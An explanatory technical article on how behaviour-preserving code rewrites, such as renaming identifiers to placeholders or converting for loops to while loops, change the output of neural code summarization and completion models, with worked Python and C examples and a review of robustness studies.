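# How renaming identifiers and rewriting statements affects neural code summarization and code completion

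## What code summarizers and completers do, and what a rewrite can test

Neural code summarizers are language models that write short descriptions of source code. Neural code completers continue unfinished code. Both learn from large collections of human-written programs, and their output can change when someone edits the code without changing what the program does, for instance by renaming a variable.

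*A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Java method, `createTypesTableNames`, that takes a list of classes, looks up the database table for each, and returns the table names in capitals. A summarizer built on the Transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, described it as "create the table names for the given table". When the researchers replaced the method's `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop, the summary became "create a table descriptor for the given table". When they instead renamed the variables in the original method to `var_1`, `var_2` and so on, the summary became "create the types of the types".

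All three versions of the method do the same thing. The summary of the original is roughly right, though the method receives classes, not a table. The summary of the `while` version names an intermediate object, a "descriptor", which matches part of the class name `DbEntityDescriptor` that appears in every version. The summary of the renamed version misses the method's purpose completely, although the researchers kept the method's name and the renamed code still calls `getTableName`. One method picked for illustration shows only that summaries can change in these ways, and the model was small by present standards.

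### The two tasks

The following Python function counts the words in a list that are longer than a given limit.

```python
def count_long(words, limit):
    total = 0
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Code summarization means writing a natural-language description of such a function, perhaps "Count the words longer than the limit." In the notation of Li and colleagues, the model looks for the summary *s* that maximizes *P(s | c)*, the probability of the summary given the code *c*. Researchers usually compare the result with a reference summary that a person wrote for the same function. The shortest form of the task is method-name prediction, in which the researcher hides the name `count_long` and the model proposes a name from the body alone. This is much the same task, since a good function name is already a summary in two or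 three words.

Code completion covers several tasks. In next-token completion, the model predicts one element of the code from everything before it. After `for word in`, for example, the likely next token is `words`. In function completion, the model writes the rest of a function from its first lines. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave models a function's signature and the beginning of its body, then ran unit tests on the completed functions. A unit test calls the function with a known input and checks the answer, so `count_long(["a", "tree"], 2)` has to return 1. Programmers also edit in the middle of existing code, so a third task is filling a gap. If someone deletes the `if` line above, the model must supply it from the code on both sides, and the indented `total += 1` underneath strongly suggests that a condition belongs there.

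Renaming affects the two tasks differently because a completion has to use the names already in the program, while an English summary need not repeat any of them. If `words` is renamed to `var0`, the correct token after `for word in` also becomes `var0`, and `words` would be an error. A completer's output is therefore "the same" only if it is the same program under the new names. Shen and colleagues handled this by applying the same replacements to the visible lines, the hidden remainder and the function name that the tests call.

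### What the compiler, the model and the human reader take from the text

A compiler first splits the program text into tokens, the smallest units that the language's grammar recognizes. It splits `x+1` into an identifier, an operator and a number, and extra spaces make no difference. An identifier is a name the programmer chooses for a variable, parameter, function or class. For a local variable, the compiler only needs to determine which occurrences refer to the same variable, so any spelling works if it is used consistently.

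Language models use a different kind of token as well. Most rely on byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the pairs that occur together most often in a large body of text. Frequent words end up as one token and rare ones as several. *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (Saad, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `getUserDetails`, which may become `get`, `User` and `Details`, as a programmer would divide it. The splits are often less natural. According to *Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion* (2020), `array_inner_product` may become `array`, `_`, `in`, `ner`, `_`, `prod`, `uct`. On a collection of C and C++ code, Saad and colleagues found that byte-pair tokenizers produced sequences about twice as long as a grammar-based tokenizer did.

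A rename therefore removes or replaces words that carry meaning, and it also changes the number of tokens and where the boundaries between them fall. Li, Deng and Nie (2025) studied the second change by itself in *TokDrift*. In one case, they inserted a space between the dot and the word in `.factorial`. The tokens changed from `.factor` and `ial` to a dot and a whole word, and a model's translation of the program into another programming language went from wrong to right. They wrote 24 such rules, of which eighteen insert spaces and six change only the casing style of names, as from `input_clipboard` to `inputClipboard`. They tested nine models on bug fixing, summarization and translation between programming languages. The answers of the strongest, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse on 6.09 percent of the inputs that a rule had altered. Random sampling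 cannot explain these changes, because the models always chose the most probable next token. Part of the effect of an ordinary rename may also come from the change in tokens, whatever the new name means.

Human readers rely heavily on names. In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues (2007) showed 128 programmers up to twelve short functions without comments and asked what each one was for. Each function had three versions, with identifiers written as full words, abbreviations or single letters. The programmers' descriptions scored an average of 3.91 out of 5 with full words, 3.72 with abbreviations and 3.10 with single letters. Only the single letters were significantly worse. The exception was quicksort, a sorting algorithm that most programmers have studied, where single letters did no harm. The researchers concluded that the structure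 of the code was enough to identify it.

Names can also mislead. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) gave nine professional developers six methods from widely used Java libraries, either with the original variable names or with single letters that the experimenter later replaced with the real names. Starting from single letters slowed the developers significantly on three of the six methods. But on a method that replaces individual characters in a text, two of the four developers who had the original names from the start gave the same wrong answer, because they took `searchChars` and `replaceChars` to mean a phrase to find and a phrase to put in its place. Everyone who started from single letters got it right. The sample is tiny, but the names came from production code and the experimenters had not picked them for being bad.

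How much names matter to people also depends on the task. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin and colleagues (2018) asked 88 Java developers to find a semantic defect in code, and descriptive names made them about 14 percent faster. The advantage disappeared when the developers only had to find a syntax error.

### Two channels, and why code is predictable

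*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes this division of readers as two channels. The algorithmic channel specifies what the computer does. The natural-language channel consists of identifiers and comments, which explain the code's purpose to people and do not affect how it runs. In the paper's example, a developer who trusts the name of a function correctly called `quicksort` does not have to work through the algorithm by hand. Later work on language models often calls the two channels structure and naming. *NatGen* (2022) points out that the precision of the algorithmic channel makes it possible to transform a program and keep its meaning.

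In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to summarize a Python class that implements Minesweeper. With names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won` in place, the model identified the game and described how a player wins. When the researchers obscured the names but kept the structure, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game.

Identifiers also account for almost 70 percent of the characters in code, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017). Their share of compiler tokens is smaller, about a third in large open-source projects by a count that Avidan and Feitelson cite. Renaming most of the identifiers in a function therefore changes much more of the text than rewriting a loop header, though it is the smaller change for the compiler.

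Code is highly repetitive, even though programmers can choose names freely. *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle et al., 2012) proposed that real programs, like everyday speech, are mostly simple and predictable enough for statistical models to capture. In its example, a programmer has typed `for (i=0;i<10`, and nearly anyone who writes code can guess that `i++) {` comes next.

They tested the idea with n-gram models, which estimate the probability of each token from the few tokens before it by counting sequences in a body of text. They measured cross-entropy, the average surprise per token in bits. For a text of *n* tokens to which the model assigns probability *p*, it equals −(1/*n*) log₂ *p*. A cross-entropy of 2 bits corresponds to an average uncertainty equal to a choice among four equally likely tokens, and 8 bits to a choice among 256. With the longest sequences they tried, English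 had a cross-entropy of just under 8 bits. Ten Java projects, with comments removed, were far more regular, and some fell below 2 bits. A model trained on one project always did worse on the others than on unseen lines from its own, so part of the regularity was specific to the project. They noted that each project has its own vocabulary and its own habits of looping and calling methods.

Large neural models have replaced n-gram models, but they also learn which tokens usually follow others. The same computation can be written in many ways, and Casalnuovo and colleagues argue that programmers settle on only a few of them because they expect other people to read the code. For example, hardly anyone writes `1+i` instead of `i+1`, though the two are equivalent. An automatic rewrite ignores these habits, so it can turn common code into an equivalent version that the model has rarely or never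 seen in training. This is a reason to expect models to do worse on rewritten code.

### Behaviour-preserving rewrites

A behaviour-preserving rewrite changes a program's source code without changing what the program does. Researchers usually call this a "semantics-preserving transformation". Li and colleagues sort theirs into five groups, which include adding unrelated comments and useless statements. The two kinds relevant here are changes to identifiers and changes to the form of statements.

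Renaming replaces an identifier everywhere it occurs. The new names may be placeholder names, which say nothing about purpose:

```python
def count_long(var0, var1):
    var2 = 0
    for var3 in var0:
        if len(var3) > var1:
            var2 += 1
    return var2
```

A statement-level rewrite changes the form of a statement and keeps the names. Here the `for` loop has become a `while` loop:

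```python
def count_long(words, limit):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(words):
        word = words[i]
        if len(word) > limit:
            total += 1
        i += 1
    return total
```

The three versions return the same number for any list of words. The renamed function has the same structure as the original and differs only in its names. The `while` version reaches the same result by different steps and needs a counter, `i`, that the original did not have, so a rewrite aimed at structure can also slightly change the names a model sees. Some names have to stay the same, such as `len`, which is built into Python and would break the program if renamed.

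To test a model with such a rewrite, the experimenter gives it the original and the rewritten code and keeps everything else the same. If the model is deterministic and its output changes, the wording or form of the code must have caused the change, because both versions behave identically. An unchanged output is weaker evidence about what the model relies on. A summarizer that produced "Process the data" for every function would be stable under renaming but useless, so stability is meaningful only if the model also responds when an edit changes what the program does.

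Whether the output should stay the same when the behaviour does depends on the task. Someone who asks what `count_long` returns for a particular list should get the same answer for all three versions. A completer given the first lines of the renamed function can still write a remainder that passes the tests. The answer is less clear for summaries, because readers often want to know what the code is for. The version with placeholder names still counts the items longer than a limit, but nothing in its body indicates that the items are words rather than file names or lists.

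## Choosing which names to change and what to change them to

Renaming a variable with a text editor's find-and-replace command is unsafe because the command matches spelling, and the same spelling can refer to different things in one program. The following function returns the average delay of one airline's flights.

```python
def average_delay(flights, airline):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for flight in flights:
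        if flight.airline == airline:
            total += flight.delay
            count += 1
    if count == 0:
        return None
    return round(total / count, ndigits=1)
```

The word `airline` appears three times. Two of these refer to the parameter, but the one in `flight.airline` is an attribute, a value that each flight record holds under that name. If find-and-replace changes all three to `para1`, the function tries to read a `para1` attribute that no flight record has, and Python stops with an error.

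### The renaming procedure

A renaming tool starts by parsing the code into a syntax tree, which represents the code's grammatical structure. In the tree, a function might contain a loop, the loop might contain a condition, and so on down to single names and numbers. The tree distinguishes the variable `airline` from the attribute `.airline`.

The tool then finds each binding and all its references. A binding gives a name its meaning, as in a parameter list, an assignment or the head of a loop, and a reference uses the name. Each language has its own rules for matching them. According to the Python documentation, a binding anywhere in a block makes every use of that name in the block refer to the local variable, even on earlier lines. In the example, `total` appears in the assignment `total = 0`, the addition inside the loop and the last line, and all three have to change together. If a nested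 function read `total`, that use would have to change too, unless the nested function assigned its own `total`.

After determining which names it may change, the tool picks new ones that do not clash with names already in use. Some clashes change the result without an error. If `count` becomes `total`, the two variables merge, and the function returns 1.0 for almost every airline that has flights. Other clashes cause a crash. If `total` becomes `round`, the binding rule makes `round` a local variable throughout the function, and the program crashes when the last line calls a number as a function. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, guard against clashes when they rename variables in whole software projects. Their tool looks for a synonym in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.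 If it finds no suitable synonym, or if the synonym already occurs anywhere in the file, it generates a random name of five lowercase letters.

A tool should replace all the names in one pass, using one table of old and new names. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) describes renaming rules that each apply a single mapping to the whole program. One of them gives an identifier the name of another identifier from the same program. If a tool tries to swap two names in two passes, first turning every `total` into `count` and then every `count` into `total`, both variables end up as `total`.

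The last step is to check that nothing else has changed. Shen and colleagues compare the syntax trees of the two versions and require them to be identical apart from the renamed identifiers. This catches a lost bracket or a changed operator, but a comparison that ignores all names would miss `count` and `total` being given the same name, because the tree keeps its shape. The tool also has to go through both trees together and confirm that each variable has the same new name wherever it occurs and shares it with no other variable in the same scope. Two programs that pass are alpha-equivalent, meaning they differ only in a consistent choice of names. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues explicitly checked for alpha-equivalence and also parsed and compiled the code. Running the program's tests on both versions can still reveal mistakes that comparing the trees does not.

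### Names that are unsafe or unfair to change

Shen and colleagues call their renaming framework Face/Off. It renames only identifiers that the code in front of the model defines itself, and it excludes cases in which a name can affect how the program finds things at run time or interacts with other code. Several kinds of name fall outside this rule:

- **External functions.** As with `len` earlier, a tool cannot safely rename `round`, which belongs to Python, or a function whose definition is in another file.
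- **Attributes.** `.delay` has to match whatever the flight records contain, and their definition is somewhere else.
- **Keyword arguments.** `ndigits` is the name that `round` gives to one of its own parameters. The same problem arises in reverse if another part of the program calls `average_delay(flights=today, airline="KLM")`, because renaming the parameters then breaks the caller.
- **Names that the program looks up at run time.** Python's `locals()` returns a function's variables as a table indexed by name, so code that asks for `locals()["total"]` fails once `total` has another name. The old name is inside a string, where a search for references does not find it.
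- **Names that tests call.** A test that calls `average_delay` cannot run a function called `func0`. Face/Off does rename functions, so its tests call the new name.

Renaming can also be unfair to the model even when the code still works. Suppose a function passes a price to `apply_surcharge`, which is defined in another file. The name is the only evidence of what the call does, and without it a person couldn't describe the function properly either. Shen and colleagues note that such incomplete snippets are common in CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions and their descriptions from open-source projects.

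They tested external names in a separate experiment. Their tool adds a line such as `func1 = round` at the start of the function and uses `func1` from then on, so the program still works but the original name appears only in the added line. Because that line also changes the code, they included a control with a similar piece of useless code and no further renaming. Scores fell further than in the control for all four models (GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o-mini), but the added line makes this weaker evidence than ordinary renaming provides.

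Mahmud and colleagues use a much stricter rule. Their tool considers only variables that get their value from a plain assignment inside a function. It excludes function names, parameters, loop variables, very short names, and names that the code imports or declares as global. It also skips a variable if the code calls it, passes it as an argument, reads an attribute or element of it, assigns it the result of a call, makes it a second name for another variable, or assigns to it more than once. The two rules give opposite results for the example function.

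| Name in the example | Rule of Shen and colleagues | Rule of Mahmud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| `average_delay` | Change, and update the tests | Keep (function name) |
| `flights`, `airline` | Change | Keep (parameters) |
| `total`, `count` | Change | Keep (each `+=` assigns again) |
| `flight` | Change | Keep (loop variable) |
| `.airline`, `.delay` | Keep (attributes) | Keep |
| `round`, `ndigits` | Keep (part of Python) | Keep |

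The strict rule, read literally, leaves nothing to rename. Mahmud and colleagues have a practical reason for it. They rewrite thousands of places in a project at once, so even a rule that rarely fails will probably fail somewhere, and their tool skips any place where it cannot establish from the code that the change is safe. It also leaves test files untouched, so the same tests can be run on both versions. Because the rule keeps most of the informative names, it only weakly tests how much a model relies on names. Each version also combines three of 14 kinds of rewrite, of which renaming is only one, so their overall results cannot isolate its effect. The rule of Shen and colleagues suits short, complete functions, where a tool can find every use of a name.

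### Choosing the new names

The new names determine what the experiment tests. The table shows the example function under five naming schemes, with everything else unchanged.

| Original | Near-synonym | Placeholder | Random string | Look-alike | Donor program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `average_delay` | `mean_lateness` | `func0` | `xk27` | `lIlI` | `cheapest_price` |
| `flights` | `trips` | `para0` | `z5h1` | `IlIl` | `prices` |
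| `airline` | `carrier` | `para1` | `p8c3` | `llIl` | `currency` |
| `total` | `accumulated` | `var0` | `m4t9` | `lIIl` | `lowest` |
| `count` | `number` | `var1` | `r2v6` | `IIll` | `position` |
| `flight` | `trip` | `var2` | `b7w0` | `lllI` | `price` |

With placeholders, the complete function reads:

```python
def func0(para0, para1):
    var0 = 0
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in para0:
        if var2.airline == para1:
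            var0 += var2.delay
            var1 += 1
    if var1 == 0:
        return None
    return round(var0 / var1, ndigits=1)
```

With names from a donor program, in this case an imaginary function that finds the lowest price in a list, it reads:

```python
def cheapest_price(prices, currency):
    lowest = 0
    position = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price.airline == currency:
            lowest += price.delay
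            position += 1
    if position == 0:
        return None
    return round(lowest / position, ndigits=1)
```

Renaming variables to near-synonyms tests whether a model is sensitive to small differences in wording. A language model can propose the new names automatically. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a set of robustness tests for code generation, hides every occurrence of a variable and uses CodeBERT, a model trained to fill in hidden tokens in code, to suggest names for each gap. It then picks the candidate with the highest combined score. In the paper's example, a function called `remove_Occ` deletes a character from a string `s`, and CodeBERT's replacement for `s` is `lines`. That name fits the surrounding code, but it suggests several lines of text where the function has a single string. A name that is likely in context is therefore not always a synonym, and someone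 should read a sample of the proposals before describing the changes as mild.

Comparing a model's results on placeholders with its results on the original names shows how much it gained from the meaning of those names. Placeholders still reveal some structure, since `para0` is clearly a parameter. Le and colleagues keep this information on purpose, with placeholders such as `class1`, `method1` and `var1`. Shen and colleagues point out that such code resembles some real code, including the output of decompilers, which reconstruct source code from compiled programs.

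Like placeholders, random strings carry no meaning, but they also hide each name's role. Wang and colleagues use half letters and half digits, so `s` becomes `z5`. If a model does worse with random strings than with placeholders, missing meaning cannot be the reason. The unusual text and the tokens it produces are more likely causes. Le and colleagues test four schemes, including look-alike strings, which make variables hard to tell apart. The versions in the table use only lowercase L and capital I. A compiler can distinguish them, but a person easily loses track, and a model has to match long runs of nearly identical characters.

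The remaining schemes use real words that do not fit the code. Le and colleagues take some names from an unrelated field, such as the medical terms `adrenaline_fd` and `glucagon_d6`, which do not suggest a plausible but wrong purpose for the code. They also use misleading names that do, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. A model that relies on names should lose accuracy with the medical terms and give specific wrong answers with the misleading names.

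Face/Off takes its misleading names from a randomly chosen donor program and assigns them by type and order of appearance, as in the table, so the first parameter gets the name of the donor's first parameter. Comparing the model's answer with the donor's own description then shows whether the answer has moved towards it. This method gives less control than writing misleading names by hand, because Shen and colleagues did not require the donor to have a different purpose. Where they had class labels, they took donors from a different class of program, but two unrelated functions can still use similar words by accident.

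Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, put a number on how misleading a set of names is. They represent each name as a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which names with similar meanings are close together. The distance *D* between two versions of a program is the average distance between its old and new names, with an adjustment for new names that are more suggestive than the old ones. They then calculate

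Δ = *D*(original → misleading) − *D*(original → uninformative).

The second term is the distance caused by losing the original meaning, so Δ estimates how much the wrong meaning adds. The measure uses each name alone, so it can miss a name that misleads only in the context of the surrounding code.

A shuffle, such as the one in the COBOL study, keeps all the original words but assigns them to the wrong variables. It tests whether a model connects each word with its variable or only picks up the general topic. Shen and colleagues also used a shuffle, but only in a side experiment.

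The number of names changed matters as much as the renaming scheme. Wang and colleagues rename only the variable that occurs most often in the code they show the model, while Shen and colleagues rename every identifier their rule allows. Two studies can therefore both report the effect of placeholder names after changing very different numbers of names.

### Names found by searching

Another approach is to look for names that make a particular model fail. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps. It prepares candidate names, ranks the variables by how strongly the model's output depends on them, and tries replacements until the output changes. In the paper's example, a model has to identify which programming exercise a Java program solves. The program reads some numbers and works out how many times all of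 them can be halved. The model identified the exercise correctly at first, but named a different one after a single variable was renamed from `count` to `nil`.

A search guided by the model's feedback shows that a harmful name exists, but not how often a programmer would choose one. For this reason, Mahmud and colleagues choose their rewrites at random, without feedback from the model, and report averages over many versions. They note that a search could only increase the damage. The two kinds of result measure different things, so they should not be compared directly.

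Some searches change more than names. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) replaces the tokens that most influence a model's output, and a replacement may add or omit an operator, as a typing error might. It does not require the same replacement everywhere a variable occurs. The altered code can therefore behave differently or fail to run, so a different description of it may be correct. The results show that CodeT5, CodeBERT and other models of that time are sensitive to small edits, but not how they respond to renaming that preserves behaviour.

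### Why function names need separate treatment

In the example, `average_delay` contains most of the information in a one-line description, whereas `total` and `count` could appear in thousands of unrelated functions. Shen and colleagues changed one randomly chosen identifier in each snippet and compared the summaries. The average score on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference summary, was 16.78 after a change to the function name, 18.49 after a change to a parameter and 19.03 after a change to a local variable. Changing the function name had the largest effect even though it occurred only 1.1 times per snippet on average, compared with 3.3 times for parameters and 2.5 for variables. They do not report these averages separately for each model.

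Names and reference summaries generally share words. *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization* (2019) found that, on average, more than 30 percent of the words in a comment also occur in the method it describes. In *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024) measured this overlap for individual functions as the share of tokens in the description that also appear in the code, and found that models usually scored higher where this share was higher.

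Suppose the example function's reference summary is "Return the average delay of an airline's flights." Counting whole words and ignoring endings, five of the eight words (return, average, delay, airline and flights) occur in the original code. In the placeholder version, the share falls to three of eight (return, delay and airline), and the last two occur only as attributes. A model that copies words from the code would therefore score lower after the renaming, even if it understood both versions equally well.

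Haldar and Hockenmaier changed only the function names in two ways. They either replaced each letter with the next in the alphabet, so `get_vid_from_url` became `hfu_wje_gspn_vsm`, or used the name of a different function, such as `train`. They also tried removing the whole body and keeping only the first line. CodeT5, a small model from 2021 with 220 million parameters, scored higher on the first line alone than on a complete function with a scrambled name (13.94 against 11.59 on BLEU, another overlap score). The larger PaLM 2 and Llama 2 models scored higher on the complete function, so they made more use of the body. The letter shift is a poor choice for testing current models because they may be able to reverse it. A placeholder such as `func0` avoids this problem because it doesn't encode the original name.

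Names can also be changed only slightly. Wang and colleagues take names such as `find_char_long` and change the style (`findCharLong`), introduce a typing error (`finf_char_long`) or substitute a synonym (`discover_char_long`). These variants resemble what different programmers might type and keep most of the meaning. They cannot be used to measure how much a model relies on the function name, because the name is still there in a slightly different form.

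For code completion, the effect of a function name depends on what else the prompt contains. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (2022) compared meaningless function names such as `f_3844801` with names made from the first few important words of the task description. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the meaningful names barely helped. The description was already in the prompt, so a name made from it added no information. An experiment that renames the function but leaves a full description above it will probably find a small effect for the same reason. Shen and colleagues left out the description when they tested completion on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with unit tests.

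### Names left behind in docstrings, comments and tests

A renamed function often comes with other text that still contains the old names. In the following fragment, the function has placeholder names, but three leftovers from the original code reveal its purpose.

```python
def func0(para0, para1):
    """Return the average delay of an airline's flights.

    >>> average_delay([], "KLM") is None
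    True
    """
    # Ignore flights of other airlines.
    var0 = 0
```

The first leftover is the docstring, the description at the top of a Python function. The reference summaries in standard datasets usually come from docstrings, so a summarizer that sees the docstring can copy the answer. It would then appear robust to renaming without having needed the code at all. The comment further down leaks less, but it mentions both flights and airlines. The second leftover is the usage example in the docstring, which contains the old function name. That name reveals the function's purpose and makes the prompt inconsistent. A completer may write a call to `average_delay`, which no longer exists, and fail a test for a reason unrelated to understanding the code. Visible unit tests cause the same problem, and a test function called `test_average_delay` can leak the name even after someone has corrected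 the call inside it.

How researchers handle comments and descriptions depends on the task. For summarization, Haldar and Hockenmaier removed all comments from the 32.5 percent of their snippets that had any. Shen and colleagues stripped parameter lists, usage examples and web addresses from theirs. For completion, the description may be part of the task, so Wang and colleagues keep it and replace every mention of the old function name with the new one.

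String values can reveal the purpose too. The function `get_vid_from_url` contains patterns that match YouTube addresses, which remain in the code when the function is renamed `train`. A renaming tool has to leave them alone because they affect what the program does. The same applies to attributes, such as `.delay` and `.airline` in the example. A model that summarizes the placeholder version correctly may be relying on those two words, so a researcher should check what meaningful text remains before concluding that the model understood the loop.

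Changing too much of the surrounding text is also a mistake. If a tool replaced every occurrence of "flights" in a reference summary with `para0`, the summary would describe the code less well, and a good answer would score lower against it. Shen and colleagues therefore change a description only where it contains the exact name of the function, and leave parameter names and other words unchanged. The exact function name occurred in only 2 of their 600 descriptions, so this correction cannot have affected their results much.

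## Rewriting loops and other statements without changing what the program does

Comparing syntax trees can confirm that renaming didn't change what a program does, but it can't confirm this for a statement-level rewrite, which changes the tree itself. Whoever writes the rewrite rule has to work out why the two forms behave the same and for which programs they wouldn't, then check by running the rewritten code.

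Mahmud and colleagues say two programs "behave alike" if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same error, and have the same visible effects, such as the text they print. If one program finishes, the other must too, though they may run at different speeds.

### From `for` to `while` in C and similar languages

In C, C++ and Java, the head of a typical `for` loop has three parts. The initialization runs once, the test runs before every pass, and the increment runs after every pass. A `while` loop has only a test, so the other two parts have to move. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, write the rule as follows, with `p` for the test and `B` for the body:

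```
for (init; p; inc) {B}   ⇒   init; while (p) {B; inc}
```

This C loop adds up the first `n` numbers in `a`:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    sum += a[i];
}
```

The rule turns it into:

```c
{
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        sum += a[i];
        i++;
    }
}
```

If `n` is 2, both versions set `i` to 0, test it, add `a[0]`, increase `i`, test it, add `a[1]`, increase `i`, test it and stop. For any other `n`, the two versions also perform the same steps as each other in the same order. If `n` is 0, the first test fails and neither version adds anything.

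The rule fails when the body contains `continue`, which ends the current pass early. Suppose the loop should skip negative numbers:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    sum += a[i];
}
```

In a `for` loop, `continue` jumps to the increment, but in the `while` version it jumps to the test and skips the `i++` at the end of the body. At the first negative number, `i` stops growing and the loop repeats forever on that number. A draft of the C++20 standard defines the `for` loop by the same conversion to a `while` loop in *8 Statements [stmt.stmt]*, and lists `continue` as an exception.

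Li and colleagues deal with this in their `createTypesTableNames` example by putting a second copy of the increment directly before `continue`. He and colleagues leave loops with `continue` unchanged, which is simpler, but their experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of rewriting them.

The outer braces in the rewritten example limit `i` to the loop, as in the original. Without them, `i` would exist until the end of the surrounding block. If a second loop in that block also began with `int i = 0`, the rewritten code would declare `i` twice and the compiler would reject it.

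### Loops in Python

Python's `for` loop has no separate test or increment. It takes the next value from a list, a range of numbers or some other source until no values are left. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Python program pairs that differ by small edits, converts only loops over `range` to `while` loops. Its rule sets the loop variable to the first number, tests it against the end of the range, and adds the step at the end of the body. As with the C rule, `continue` skips that addition and causes the same endless loop.

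In Python, rewriting a `for` loop over a `range` as a `while` loop can also change what the program does. After `for i in range(3)`, `i` is 2, but after the `while` version it is 3. If the range is empty, the `for` loop never assigns `i`, but the `while` version sets it to the starting number. If the body contains `i = 10`, the `for` loop still continues with the next number in the range, but the `while` loop continues from 11.

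A Python `for` loop can have an `else` branch, which runs only if the loop ends without a `break`. A rewrite changes the program's behaviour if it drops this branch or moves its contents after the loop. A simple conversion to a `while` loop can keep the branch, because `else` works the same way on Python's `while` loops.

The most easily overlooked difference concerns the end of the range. Python computes it once, before the first pass, but it computes a `while` test again on every pass. Wang and colleagues illustrate their loop rewrite with `remove_Occ`, the function they also use to illustrate renaming. Its loop looks for the first occurrence of the character `ch` in the string `s`, joins the text before it to the text after it, and stops:

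```python
for i in range(len(s)):
    if s[i] == ch:
        s = s[:i] + s[i+1:]
        break
```

The `while` version, with the counter starting at 0, is:

```python
i = 0
while i < len(s):
    if s[i] == ch:
        s = s[:i] + s[i+1:]
        break
    i = i + 1
```

The body shortens `s`, so `len(s)` changes while the loop is running. The two versions still produce the same string, but only because `break` ends the loop immediately after the change. Without the `break`, they behave differently when `s` is "cat" and `ch` is "a":

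| `i` | `for` version without `break` | `while` version without `break` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "c" does not match | "c" does not match |
| 1 | "a" matches, `s` becomes "ct" | "a" matches, `s` becomes "ct" |
| 2 | Reads `s[2]`, which no longer exists, and stops with an error | The test `2 < 2` is false, so the loop ends with "ct" |

The `while` version does not crash, so it is not equivalent to the original. If it stores the length first, with `n = len(s)`, and tests `i < n`, it crashes in the same place as the original. Another example by Wang and colleagues uses the test `i in list(range(len(s)))`, which Python also recomputes on every pass. This test is unusual, so a model may respond to it as well as to the change of loop.

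Even with the `break`, the two versions can leave different values in `i`. If "cat" does not contain the character, `i` ends as 2 in one version and 3 in the other. This matters for function completion because the loop is in the half of the function given to the model, and the half it generates may use `i`. The rewrite therefore has to be correct for any continuation. A useful check is to attach the original second half to the rewritten first half and run the unit tests. If they fail, the rewrite is incorrect.

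### A safer rewrite for Python

Loops over other sources of values need a different method. The `while` version of `count_long` in the first section reads `words[i]`, which works if `words` is a list but crashes if it is a set, because Python sets have no numbered positions. The original function works with both.

Mahmud and colleagues avoid counters altogether. Behind the scenes, a Python `for` loop asks its source for an iterator, an object that hands out one value at a time, and requests values until the iterator signals that none are left. Their rewrite writes out these steps. The following function finds the first word longer than a limit:

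```python
def first_long(words, limit):
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > limit:
            found = word
            break
    else:
        found = None
    return found
```

Their method turns it into code like this:

```python
def first_long(words, limit):
    it_qx = iter(words)
    done_qx = True
    while True:
        try:
            word = next(it_qx)
        except StopIteration:
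            break
        if len(word) > limit:
            found = word
            done_qx = False
            break
    if done_qx:
        found = None
    return found
```

`iter` gets the iterator once, before the loop starts, and `next` gets a value at the start of each pass. A `continue` in the body is safe because it returns to the top, where `next` runs. The loop variable also keeps its last value, as in the original. `next` raises `StopIteration` when no values are left.

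The flag `done_qx` replaces the `else` branch. A `while True` loop can end only through a `break` or by leaving the function, so an `else` branch attached to it would never run. The rewrite sets the flag to false before every `break` that came from the original loop. If the flag is still true after the loop, the values ran out and the code from the `else` branch runs. A `break` inside a nested loop stays unchanged because it does not end the outer loop.

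The new names have a random ending so that they do not clash with existing ones. The tool skips a loop if the program has redefined `iter`, `next` or `StopIteration`, because the rewritten loop would use the program's definition instead of the built-in one. It also skips asynchronous loops, which use a different mechanism.

A loop such as `for x in a, b` needs brackets around the two values. Without them, the rewrite would produce `iter(a, b)`, an iterator that calls `a` repeatedly until it returns `b`.

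Programmers have little reason to replace a short `for` loop with an iterator, a `try` block and a flag, although Mahmud and colleagues count this rewrite among the changes that developers might routinely make. This safer rewrite also adds more text and more new names than the plain counter does, so a weaker result may reflect the unusual code more than the loss of the `for` loop. The plain counter is a fairer test for loops over `range` that pass all the checks above. An experiment that uses both forms should report their results separately.

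### Other statement-level rewrites

Most of the other rewrites change less text than a loop conversion, but many also have exceptions.

| Rewrite | Before | After | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| `while` to `for` | `while (p) {B}` | `for (; p; ) {B}` | Python has no such `for` loop |
| Swap `if` and `else` | `if p: X else: Y` | `if not (p): Y else: X` | Without the brackets, `not` may apply to only part of the condition |
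| Split a condition | `if a and b: X` | `if a:` with `if b: X` inside it | An `else` branch has to appear at both levels |
| Expand `++` | `x++` | `x += 1` | The surrounding code uses the old value of `x` |
| Expand `+=` | `x += 1` | `x = x + 1` | Lists and some other objects in Python |
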